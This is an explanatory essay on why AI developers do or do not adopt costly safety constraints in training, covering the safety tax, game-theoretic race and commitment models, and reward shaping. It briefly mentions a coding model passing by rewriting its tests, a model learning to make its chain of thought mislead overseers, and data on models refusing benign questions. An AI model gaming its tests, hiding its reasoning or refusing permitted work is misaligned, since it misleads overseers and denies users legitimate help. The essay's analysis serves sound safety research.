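# Getting AI developers to adopt costly safety constraints in training

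## What training constraints are, and why a developer might decline them

A training constraint is a safety limit that an AI developer places on how it trains a model. The developer might leave certain texts out of the training data, penalise certain behaviour, or rule out training on some part of the model's output. Such limits can make the model less capable, or make training slower or more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed survey of the evidence, found that most management of AI risk is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. So each developer mostly decides for itself whether to accept these drawbacks, while much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who never deal with that developer.

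These developers are independent in that they answer to no common authority on how to train models. They include the largest laboratories and hobbyists who download a finished model and alter it.

### How a model is made, and where a constraint can enter

A large language model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights or parameters. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. Developers first collect and clean an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The model then learns the patterns of that text during pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it makes a poor assistant because it only continues text.

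Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and receives a numerical reward for the better ones. The reward may come from human raters' preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

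Developers can apply a constraint at any of these stages, the earliest of which is choosing the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text that might help someone make a biological weapon. A keyword list cleared more than 90% of documents with almost no computation. In the fuller version of the filter, a small classifier then judged the rest, and the whole procedure took less than 1% of the computation used in training. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it in a prompt. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that filters single tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole documents. In a test that used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, the filter made training a model of 1.8 billion parameters about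 7,000 times less efficient on medicine.

Safety fine-tuning, the constraint users notice most, is a later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models on the market this autumn, describes post-training meant to produce an assistant that fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

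In reinforcement learning, a developer can also shape the reward by adding bonuses or penalties for how the model reaches its goal. For example, if a coding model earns a point whenever its program passes the tests, a shaped reward would take the point away if the model had passed by rewriting the tests. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that first fine-tunes a model to consider safety in its reasoning, then selects training prompts of moderate difficulty, and finally applies several automatically checkable rewards intended to improve safety without lowering general ability.

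The other option is to exclude something, such as the model's chain of thought, from what the reward is based on. Anthropic (2025) confirmed in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought. Overseers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained to make its reasoning look harmless can learn to mislead them.

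Many familiar safeguards are not training constraints. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable runs behind extra filters that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten or loosen a filter without retraining the model. However, people who download the weights don't get the filter with them, whereas a training constraint stays in the weights until someone trains it away.

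### The safety tax

The safety tax is whatever a developer loses by using the safer method. Many writers call it the alignment tax, and the EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* treats the two names as one idea. Technical papers often measure only a slice of it. In *SAVeR²*, $J_r$ stands for a model's performance on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ for its weights before safety training and $\theta$ for its weights afterwards. The change is

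$$\Delta_r(\theta;\theta_0) = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

and if it is negative, the tax equals the size of the drop. By this yardstick a method that doubled the training bill and held up release for half a year would count as free, provided the scores stayed where they were.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took a wider view in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the start of 2023. He separates lost performance from development costs and from delay. He also converts lost performance into money by asking how much extra computation the safer model needs, each time someone uses it, to catch up with the unsafe one. If it must always make two attempts and keep the better, the tax is 100%. If it must make four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's own figure is 40%, which counts the first attempt as an extra.)

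Leike roughly guessed that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that effort did not depend on the model's size. The delay was about nine months at first and about three once the team could reuse its data and code. These numbers are old, and he expected the delay to grow again when models became too capable for people to grade their work unaided.

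Refusals are a drawback that reasoning scores don't measure. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on cultural questions from 16 countries and found that those with instruction training refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones. Bigger models were not reliably better or worse. In two model families, though, refusals of sensitive questions rose with each further stage of post-training, which suggests that the developer's training choices determine how often its models refuse. Some of the annoyance that refusals cause looks avoidable. For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Answers that gave general information but withheld the usable details drew less than half the negative reaction of flat refusals. Models rarely answered that way by default, and the programs that score outputs during training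 undervalued such answers.

It is harder to establish whether refusals lose customers. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. As he admits, the products also differed in other ways, so the case proves little by itself.

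Developers can also reduce one part of the tax by increasing another. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it favoured wide coverage over precision in its new filters "in order to launch Fable more quickly". This spared the company a delay but inconvenienced some users with harmless requests. Those were deployment filters, but a developer in a hurry can make the same trade in safety fine-tuning by training broad refusals now and leaving the fine distinctions for later.

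### Who gains from a safer model

A developer that adopts safety constraints gets part of the benefit itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual ways this happens: customers pay more for products they trust, and a company with a safe product avoids scandals, lawsuits and heavy-handed regulation. Employees and founders may also care about doing no harm.

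Each of these channels works imperfectly. Customers cannot inspect a neural network for safety, so they cannot reward safety accurately, and the developer may also misjudge the risk. Courts may struggle to trace a harm to one training decision when a model developer, an application builder and a user all contributed to it. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it would bear only part of the loss from a very large disaster. And many of the people at risk are not customers. Making a customer-service model more polite increases sales, but removing virology papers from training data protects potential victims of an attack, almost none of whom will ever know about it or pay for it.

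Askell and colleagues define a collective-action problem as a situation in which all parties would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect. This loosens an older definition by the political theorist Jon Elster, under which defecting is in each party's interest whatever the others do, rather than only given what it expects them to do. Under Elster's definition, a lab would decline a constraint even if it were certain that every rival had adopted it, so a pact would need an enforcer. Under the looser one, a lab might adopt the constraint if it trusted its rivals to do the same. A conditional commitment, meaning a promise to adopt a measure if named others do too, could then work, especially if outsiders can check how a developer trained its model.

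There are decent reasons to think the description fits. Suppose several labs are building similar models and first place is worth more than second. If one lab trims its safety work to move faster, the others trim theirs to keep up, and all of them end up about where they would have been anyway, but with riskier models. Customers add to the pressure. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for models sold over the internet to other businesses, because those buyers can easily switch. Even without a race, labs would have a reason to free-ride. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, so a lab that prevents a disaster is partly protecting its competitors at its own expense.

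The fit still depends on assumptions that may fail. First place may not be worth much, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues concede this and present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. A second assumption, which gets less attention, is that the labs themselves are worse off when everyone skips the constraint. If the harm falls entirely on outsiders, the labs have no common interest in restraint and nothing to gain from an agreement, so law or liability would have to constrain them instead. Fear of a shared disaster gives them a common interest. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) notes that after the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own private regulator. Finally, even a monopolist would decline some constraints, because they make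 the product worse or delay it and bring in nothing. Promises from rivals would not make those constraints worth adopting.

### Constraints that pay for themselves

Some researchers think this account is too pessimistic. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that certain safety methods improve the product so much that labs adopt them for competitive reasons. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on raters' preferences and was used to turn base models into assistants. Researchers developed it partly as a safety technique, and every major lab adopted it without an agreement to do so.

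There is good early evidence that training with human feedback need not make a model less useful. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that small models did worse on many tests after this training, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

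A commenter on the 2024 essay replied, rightly it seems, that raters in this kind of training reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. If they were told to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably lose no capability and might gain some, since it would stop refusing requests. We can therefore infer little about the harmlessness part from the commercial success of the two together. Anthropic's 2022 paper itself measured a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, though it eased as models grew.

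Part of the optimistic view still holds, and it is important. The size of the tax varies by method and has to be measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. Where the tax is zero or negative, developers don't need a treaty to adopt a safety method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it advises inventors of safety methods to fit them into existing training pipelines, because developers are more likely to use methods that are simple and do little damage to capability. The advice is sensible, but the paper doesn't test whether developers behave this way. The EA Forum entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with describing the general choice between getting developers to accept the tax and making it smaller.

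### Large labs and the long tail

A handful of large labs train the most capable models, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch. These companies have brands, paying customers, lawyers and regulators, so they get a fair share of the private benefit of safety. They are also the ones competing with each other most intensely. If they keep their weights private, they can make up for a weak training constraint with filters and monitoring.

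The other group consists of developers who publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain, and the far larger number of people who fine-tune those models. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released open weights, and companies of that size have reputations to protect whether or not they release weights. The group also includes small teams and individuals, for whom retraining can be cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite work that produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Developers working at that scale may have no customers to reassure and little risk of being sued, and it remains unclear who is accountable when a modified model does harm.

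Publishing a model's weights also changes the developer's incentives. The developer cannot recall the model or watch how people use it, so training is almost its only chance to build in a lasting safeguard. But others can undo safety fine-tuning fairly easily, which gives the developer less reason to do it. Adding knowledge that the model never learned is harder, so a large developer's decision about pretraining data carries over to everyone who builds on its model, whatever they would have chosen themselves.

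### Kinds of evidence

Bengio and colleagues list how to encourage or enforce the adoption of safeguards as an open question in the field, and the existing evidence is of very different kinds. Formal models of self-interested developers can show that an outcome is possible under stated assumptions, but not that it is likely. Training experiments measure the safety tax, often on models far smaller than the ones the labs sell. Audits compare companies' promises with what they have published, so they miss anything the companies did not disclose. Histories of particular pledges and norms, and of voluntary standards in older industries, concern real decisions with money at stake, but the cases are few and the industries differ. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test which safeguards it has, though the weights don't show why the developer chose them.

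## What formal models say about when developers adopt

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why a developer might reject a constraint that it would like every developer to adopt. Suppose five developers can each adopt a constraint at a cost of 3 units of profit. Each adoption lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, which is worth 1 unit to every developer, including the adopter. A developer that adopts alone pays 3 units and gets 1 back, for a net loss of 2. If all five adopt, each pays 3 units and gets 5 back, for a net gain of 2.

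Even so, nobody adopts. Whatever the other four do, adopting brings a developer 1 and costs it 3, so it is always better off by 2 if it doesn't adopt. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game that fits Elster's stricter definition of a collective-action problem. Adding developers would not change the result. If twenty developers all adopted, each would gain 17, but each would still be better off by 2 if it abstained while the other nineteen adopted.

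Adoption becomes the developer's best choice if its cost falls below 1, because the developer's own share of the benefit then exceeds the cost. Without any cut in cost, a penalty of more than 2 for abstaining has the same effect. The two remedies add up, so if the cost falls to 2, any penalty above 1 is enough. Lowering the cost changes the developer's incentive as much as a penalty of the same size, but doesn't require anyone to detect developers who abstain.

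### When one holdout is enough to spoil it

In an all-or-nothing version of the game, adopting still costs 3, but each developer gains 5 if all five adopt and nothing otherwise. This might describe a danger that a single careless developer could cause. The table gives one developer's payoff in the original shared-benefit game and in the all-or-nothing game.

| Others who adopt | Shared benefit: adopt | Shared benefit: abstain | All-or-nothing: adopt | All-or-nothing: abstain |
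|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In the all-or-nothing game, a developer should adopt if it is sure the other four will. If it expects even one of them to abstain, it should abstain too and save its 3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Universal adoption and universal abstention are both Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

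Let $p$ be the chance that all the others adopt. Adopting is then worth $5p - 3$ and abstaining is worth nothing, so adopting pays when $p$ exceeds 0.6. Nobody needs a fine to stay honest here, since cheating on four adopters gains nothing. The obstacle is doubt about the others, and these doubts multiply. If the four others decide independently and a developer has the same confidence $q$ in each, it needs

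$$q^4 > 0.6, \quad\text{so}\quad q > 0.6^{1/4} \approx 0.88$$

A developer with nineteen rivals needs to be about 97% confident that each of them will adopt before it adopts too, and one with ninety-nine rivals needs to be about 99.5% confident. A developer that is 90% sure of each rival would adopt in a group of five, where the chance that all the others adopt is 66%. In a group of twenty that chance falls to 14%, and adopting would be foolish.

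This is why large numbers of small developers are so hard to coordinate. Several thousand people may fine-tune open-weight models, most of whom have never heard of one another, and nobody can be 99% sure of each one adopting the constraint. Adoption by everyone is more likely if their choices are correlated. If nearly all of them took their training settings from the same software, the chance that everyone adopts would be close to the chance that the software's makers build the constraint in, however many users there were.

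Leaving the tail out can also help. Suppose any four adopters were enough. A developer that expects the other four to adopt would then rather free-ride and keep its 3. But if the industry decides in advance which four must adopt, each of them is indispensable again and needs only about 84% confidence that each of the other three will adopt. A pact among a few large labs has this form, and it works only if the developers outside it cannot cause the harm by themselves.

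A conditional commitment can also turn the shared-benefit game into something like the all-or-nothing one. Suppose the five developers are offered a contract that binds them only if all of them sign. Each gets 2 if they all sign, but if one refuses, the deal collapses and everyone gets 0, so a developer can no longer get 4 at the others' expense by refusing. After signing, though, each developer could still gain another 2 by secretly skipping the constraint, so the contract does little unless outsiders can check the training.

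### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues put the problem in general form. Two companies can each cooperate, by developing responsibly, or defect. A company gets $a$ if both cooperate, $b$ if it cooperates alone, $c$ if it defects while the other cooperates, and $d$ if both defect. If $p$ is now the chance that the other company cooperates, cooperating is the better bet when

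$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d$$

Each of the five factors changes one of these quantities. High Trust raises $p$. Shared Upside raises $a$, the value of mutual cooperation. Low Exposure raises $b$, so a company loses less if it is the only one cooperating. Low Advantage lowers $c$, the reward for exploiting a cooperative rival, and Shared Downside lowers $d$, the value of a world where everyone cuts corners.

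The inequality shows when trusting rivals can make adoption worthwhile. If the other four developers in the example act as a single bloc, then in the all-or-nothing game $a$ is 2, $b$ is −3, and $c$ and $d$ are 0, which gives the threshold of 0.6 again. In the shared-benefit game $a$ is 2, $b$ is −2, $c$ is 4 and $d$ is 0, so the condition becomes $4p - 2 > 4p$, and no value of $p$ satisfies it. A developer in that game would do better by not adopting even if it were certain that its rivals would adopt. Meetings and friendly statements can't help there unless something changes the payoffs.

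Liability for accidents lowers $c$, and customers who pay more for safe products raise $a$ and $b$. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety most likely because regulators, courts and buyers have raised the minimum level of safety. Close competition has the opposite effect, since a lab gains more by cutting corners when it is nearly level with a rival.

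They also think that one-off games make the problem look worse than it is. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so a lab that cheats can expect retaliation later, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma may resemble a stag hunt. But real companies can invest too little in safety without deciding to, and a vague agreement leaves room to argue over whether anyone broke it. The five factors are a checklist of incentives, and the paper has no data on how strong each one is among AI developers.

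### Races for a prize

In the games so far, a developer that adopts loses only a fixed amount. In a race, it might also lose to someone less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can skimp on safety to finish sooner. In equilibrium, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. More surprisingly, the paper also concludes that the risk rises when teams know more about each other.

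A family of evolutionary models describes how habits spread, without assuming that every team calculates perfectly. Players in a large population meet in pairs, collect payoffs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. The researcher works out which strategy the population uses most of the time. In the original version, *To regulate or not* (2019), safe players give up some payoff each round and advance one step, while unsafe players give up nothing and advance $s > 1$ steps. The first to finish wins a large prize, which is split if players tie. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability $r$.

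If the prize is much larger than the income from each round, the results depend almost entirely on $s$ and $r$. Two unsafe teams reach the prize $s$ times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only with probability $1-r$. The pair therefore does better by being safe when $s(1-r)$ is less than 1. If $s$ is 1.5, this happens when $r$ is above 33%.

When teams imitate more successful ones, the risk must be much higher before safety spreads, because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against one opponent of each kind, a safe team collects half a prize in total, while an unsafe team collects one and a half, faster but with the risk of losing it. Safety spreads only if $3s(1-r)$ is less than 1, where $s$ is an unsafe team's speed relative to a safe team's and $r$ is its risk of losing the prize. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the risk must exceed 78%. Between 33%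 and 78%, the teams would be better off if all were safe, but imitation still makes unsafe development spread.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, report that retaliation doesn't change the outcome in this model. They added players who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move, but such a player falls behind in the first round, and a reckless rival then wins the prize. Askell and colleagues, who counted on retaliation, can also be right, because the threat works when players have plenty left to lose in later rounds and fails when a single prize at the end is worth more than all of those rounds.

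The same paper compares punishment with reward. A punishing player stays safe and slows down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct to the press or refusing to collaborate, but loses some speed itself. A rewarding player speeds up a safe partner, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishment usually does more to suppress unsafe play in the range from 33% to 78%. Unlike reward, though, punishment also suppresses fast development at low risk, where all the racers would have gained from speed, if it slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little.

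### Commitments backed by sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which players choose whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before the race, each player can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment holds only if both agree. A player that refuses can race unsafely without penalty. If a player commits and then cheats, the partner it cheated or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down.

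When partners do the punishing, players can follow one of five strategies. Some commit to playing safe and keep their word, but never punish anyone. Some refuse to commit but play safe anyway, while others refuse and play unsafe. Cheats commit and then play unsafe. Punishers commit, keep their word, punish cheats, and play unsafe against anyone who won't commit.

That last strategy does the most to discourage recklessness. A reckless team normally benefits from meeting safe ones, but teams using this strategy are safe only with partners who have promised the same, so a team that openly refuses to promise gains no advantage over them. A team that promises and then cheats does get a safe partner, but it loses speed as punishment. In the simulations, open refusers dominate when the risk is low, the committed punishers dominate at intermediate risk, and teams that are safe without any agreement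 dominate when the risk is high. In each range, the dominant behaviour is the best one for the racers as a group.

Punishing reckless developers whether or not they pledged to be safe does worse. Strong sanctions that burden the punisher little make the population too cautious when risk is low. Weaker sanctions leave a good deal of reckless behavior at intermediate risk, which the option to commit reduces. The results are similar when an institution does the punishing. Pledges still need enforcement, because developers who break them persist in the population if sanctions burden the punisher too much relative to the harm they do to their target.

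This is probably the most encouraging formal result for voluntary adoption, but it relies on some generous assumptions. Commitments are made between two players at a time, so doubts about other players don't multiply as they do in the all-or-nothing game. Han and colleagues expect larger groups to behave similarly, but leave commitments among many players to later work. Each player can also see whether its partner cheated last round, and a disaster ruins only the reckless winner. The paper calls unsafe development socially beneficial at low risk, but it counts only the racers as society, so a disaster that killed bystanders would not affect the calculation.

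Voluntary commitment does, however, have an advantage when the risk is unknown. A regulator who punishes every risk-taker has to know whether the true risk is 20% or 60%, and nobody knows this early in a technology's life. Voluntary commitment doesn't require that estimate in the model, because developers choose by imitating one another. Real labs can rely less on imitation, since they may not see many races before they have to choose. In the all-or-nothing game, a developer that estimates the benefit at 4 instead of 5 has to be 93% confident that each of its four rivals will adopt, instead of 88%, and one that estimates it at 3 will never adopt.

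### The price of computation

Training takes large amounts of computation, or compute, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked whether its price affects how careful developers are. In their model each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning the race, and more safety lowers its chance of causing a disaster that everyone pays for. Writing $Y$ for performance, $S$ for safety, and $X_Y$ and $X_S$ for the compute spent on each,

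$$Y = B X_Y^{\beta}, \qquad S = A X_S^{\alpha}\, Y^{-\theta}$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how effectively extra compute improves safety and performance, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The safety tax is represented by $\theta$, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. The tax can be zero or negative when buyers want only safe products, as they may with self-driving cars.

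If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by some factor $k$, its safety changes by a factor of $k^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. When $\theta$ is larger than $\alpha/\beta$, the exponent is negative, so using more compute for both makes the system more dangerous. Among identical developers, a higher compute price therefore improves safety if and only if $\theta$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$. When the tax $\theta$ is below that threshold, more expensive compute reduces safety because developers cut back on safety spending as well.

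A large enough subsidy for a single developer can push the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its competitors fall so far behind that it can be careful. A small subsidy can increase the danger by making the race closer. Subsidizing a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals usually improves safety, but often reduces it if the developer cares only somewhat more. A government or cloud company that wanted to reward adopters with cheap compute would need to know which case applied. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving their model numerically for chosen values, and did not estimate the real ones. Their model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, so it omits the long tail.

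Inequality between developers can help in a simpler way. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group to powerful states. Members of such a group gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. The idea also applies to labs. If one of the five developers were so large that its own adoption was worth 4 to it, it would adopt alone at a cost of 3, and the other four would benefit for free. That may describe a market leader with a great deal to lose from a scandal, but not a hobbyist.

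### People who play the race

There is little evidence on what people do in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a version of the evolutionary race in pairs. Each round, they chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player in front won a prize but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

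The payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave players a strong incentive to act unsafely. In a typical nine-round race, two players who always play safe tie and get 59 points each. A player who takes one unsafe step against a safe opponent wins the whole prize of 100. Even in the harshest condition, this carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the expected payoff is about 99.

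Unsafe play was common in every group, and the preregistered hypotheses failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the opponent's last move, and an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that being ahead made players who had just chosen safe less likely to switch. This effect only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another.

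If developers behave the same way, one lab's visible shortcut does more damage than a general rise in risk, and visible restraint may spread too. But the subjects were individuals playing for points over a few rounds, with no board of directors or lawyers, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. The experiment also doesn't cover groups, where the trust problem is worst. Pham and colleagues ran the race with up to five players, but the players were AI language models. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and some models that could reproduce the rules made errors tracking the score.

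Role-play is less rigorous than a formal model but closer to the real setting. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which people act as company executives and heads of government, a race between the firms usually develops. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's designers observed that the firms stressed safety to governments and often neglected it internally. Players may race partly because they expect the game to be about an AI race.

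### Which game are the labs in?

An essay from *TIME* magazine, reposted by the blog intuitivefred888 (2023), disputes the view that labs are trapped in an arms race. In a classic arms race, a country that gets far enough ahead wins. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case even the lab that rushes loses. Whether rushing is a losing move depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how much one party's caution protects the others, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. If the objection is right, the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and an informed, selfish lab might choose restraint.

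Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out when it would. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a steady rate $g$, with the firms' top speed set at 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms run a risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$ and its rival's progress lowers them at rate $\beta$. (These are different quantities from the exponents in the compute model.) The outcome depends on how the risk, averaged in a particular way, compares with two cutoffs:

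$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-g)\,\alpha$$

Below the lower cutoff, the firms race, and both earn more than they would by keeping pace with safety. Above the upper cutoff, which is the essay's case, racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, racing and restraint are both equilibria. Both firms prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader whose rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing.

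The essay may well be right that labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, but the middle range amounts to a stag hunt, which can also end badly. This objection is stronger if labs disagree about the danger, since a lab that thinks the risk is small will race whatever the actual risk. It is stronger still for constraints that mostly benefit outsiders, such as removing virology papers from training data. For a purely selfish lab, those constraints look more like the shared-benefit game, or like a game with no common interest at all.

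Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. In Gan's model, three labs share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize, and each considers only its own share of the risk its speed creates. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. If every lab had to raise the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 25% but could still choose its speed, the chance would fall only from 75% to 54%. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, and Gan expects it to change the race little.

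These figures illustrate a scenario. Gan took the 75% from a forecasting group's worked example and set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. The comparison between causes is more useful. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap between the race and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removing the causes, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

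That depends heavily on the assumption that there is something to win. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a race to stay ahead with no finish line, although labs would still have a reason to hurry if the gaps between them were small. Unexpectedly, in Gan's model, all labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. Real open releases are late and incomplete, so they don't have the full effect.

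The models also differ on how much one careful lab can achieve. A summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a model in which a company that credibly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too, which may benefit everyone. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all. Gan adds that with other kinds of prize, rivals might not reinforce that restraint. Much of this recent work also includes only a few players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two equal players, but acknowledges that the real race may include many private companies and smaller states.

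### What rivals can see

Labs that hold back only if others do need to know what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh tested this by letting firms keep new models private for a while before releasing them. In the middle range, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can react, which makes cheating worthwhile. Above the upper cutoff, the delay makes no difference.

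Fudenberg and Koh's result need not conflict with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, because the two concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues consider information about how capable each team is. *Information Hazards in AI Races* shows that revealing this can make a race more or less dangerous, since teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close may cut corners to win. Fudenberg and Koh's result is about detecting a broken promise. A lab could in principle prove that it had kept a constraint without revealing how good its next model was.

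Training constraints are harder to observe than the speeds in these formal models. A rival can test what a new release can do, but can't tell from it which documents the developer removed from the training data or what the training reward penalised. A broken promise could therefore go unnoticed for much longer than the time between building an AI model and releasing it, and some violations might never be discovered.

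## What training experiments show about the cost

Training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward. If that behaviour also does harm, a developer who wants less harm has to settle for something that earns less. Let $\pi$ be a policy, meaning a model's whole way of behaving, $T(\pi)$ the average task reward it earns and $H(\pi)$ the average harm it does. Constrained training looks for

$$\max_\pi\; T(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(\pi)\le h$$

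where $h$ is the most harm the developer will accept. The cap removes some policies from the choice, so the best one left can never earn more than the best one overall.

Developers often put a price on harm instead of capping it. The shaped reward is then

$$R_\lambda(\pi)=T(\pi)-\lambda H(\pi)$$

Suppose training can reach two policies. Policy A solves 90% of tasks and breaks rules in 10%, while policy B solves 84% and breaks rules in 1%. If the reward is 1 for each solved task, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each task in which the policy breaks rules, the average reward is $0.90-0.10\lambda$ for A and $0.84-0.01\lambda$ for B. Training therefore picks B once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.06/0.09$, or about 0.67. Raising the penalty past that point cuts rule-breaking from 10% to 1% of tasks and lowers task success by 6 points, while any smaller penalty leaves both unchanged.

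A selfish developer will choose $\lambda$ based on its own losses. If a broken rule hurts the developer a fifth as much as an unsolved task, its $\lambda$ is 0.2 and it stays with A, even if the same breach hurts the public ten times as much. Suppose a new training method produces a policy C, which solves 89% of tasks and breaks rules in 1%. C scores higher than A once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.11, so this developer would adopt it without any agreement or law. Much of the research on the safety tax is a search for policies like C.

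Some additions to a reward have no such price. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add hints to a reward without changing which policy is best, a technique known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, and a step from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Take $\gamma=1$ and a coding model that gains 0.3 for fixing a failing test. If it breaks the test again, it pays the 0.3 back. Over a whole task these payments cancel, except for the difference between the final score and the starting one. If all finished tasks end on the same score, every policy collects the same total and A keeps its lead over B.

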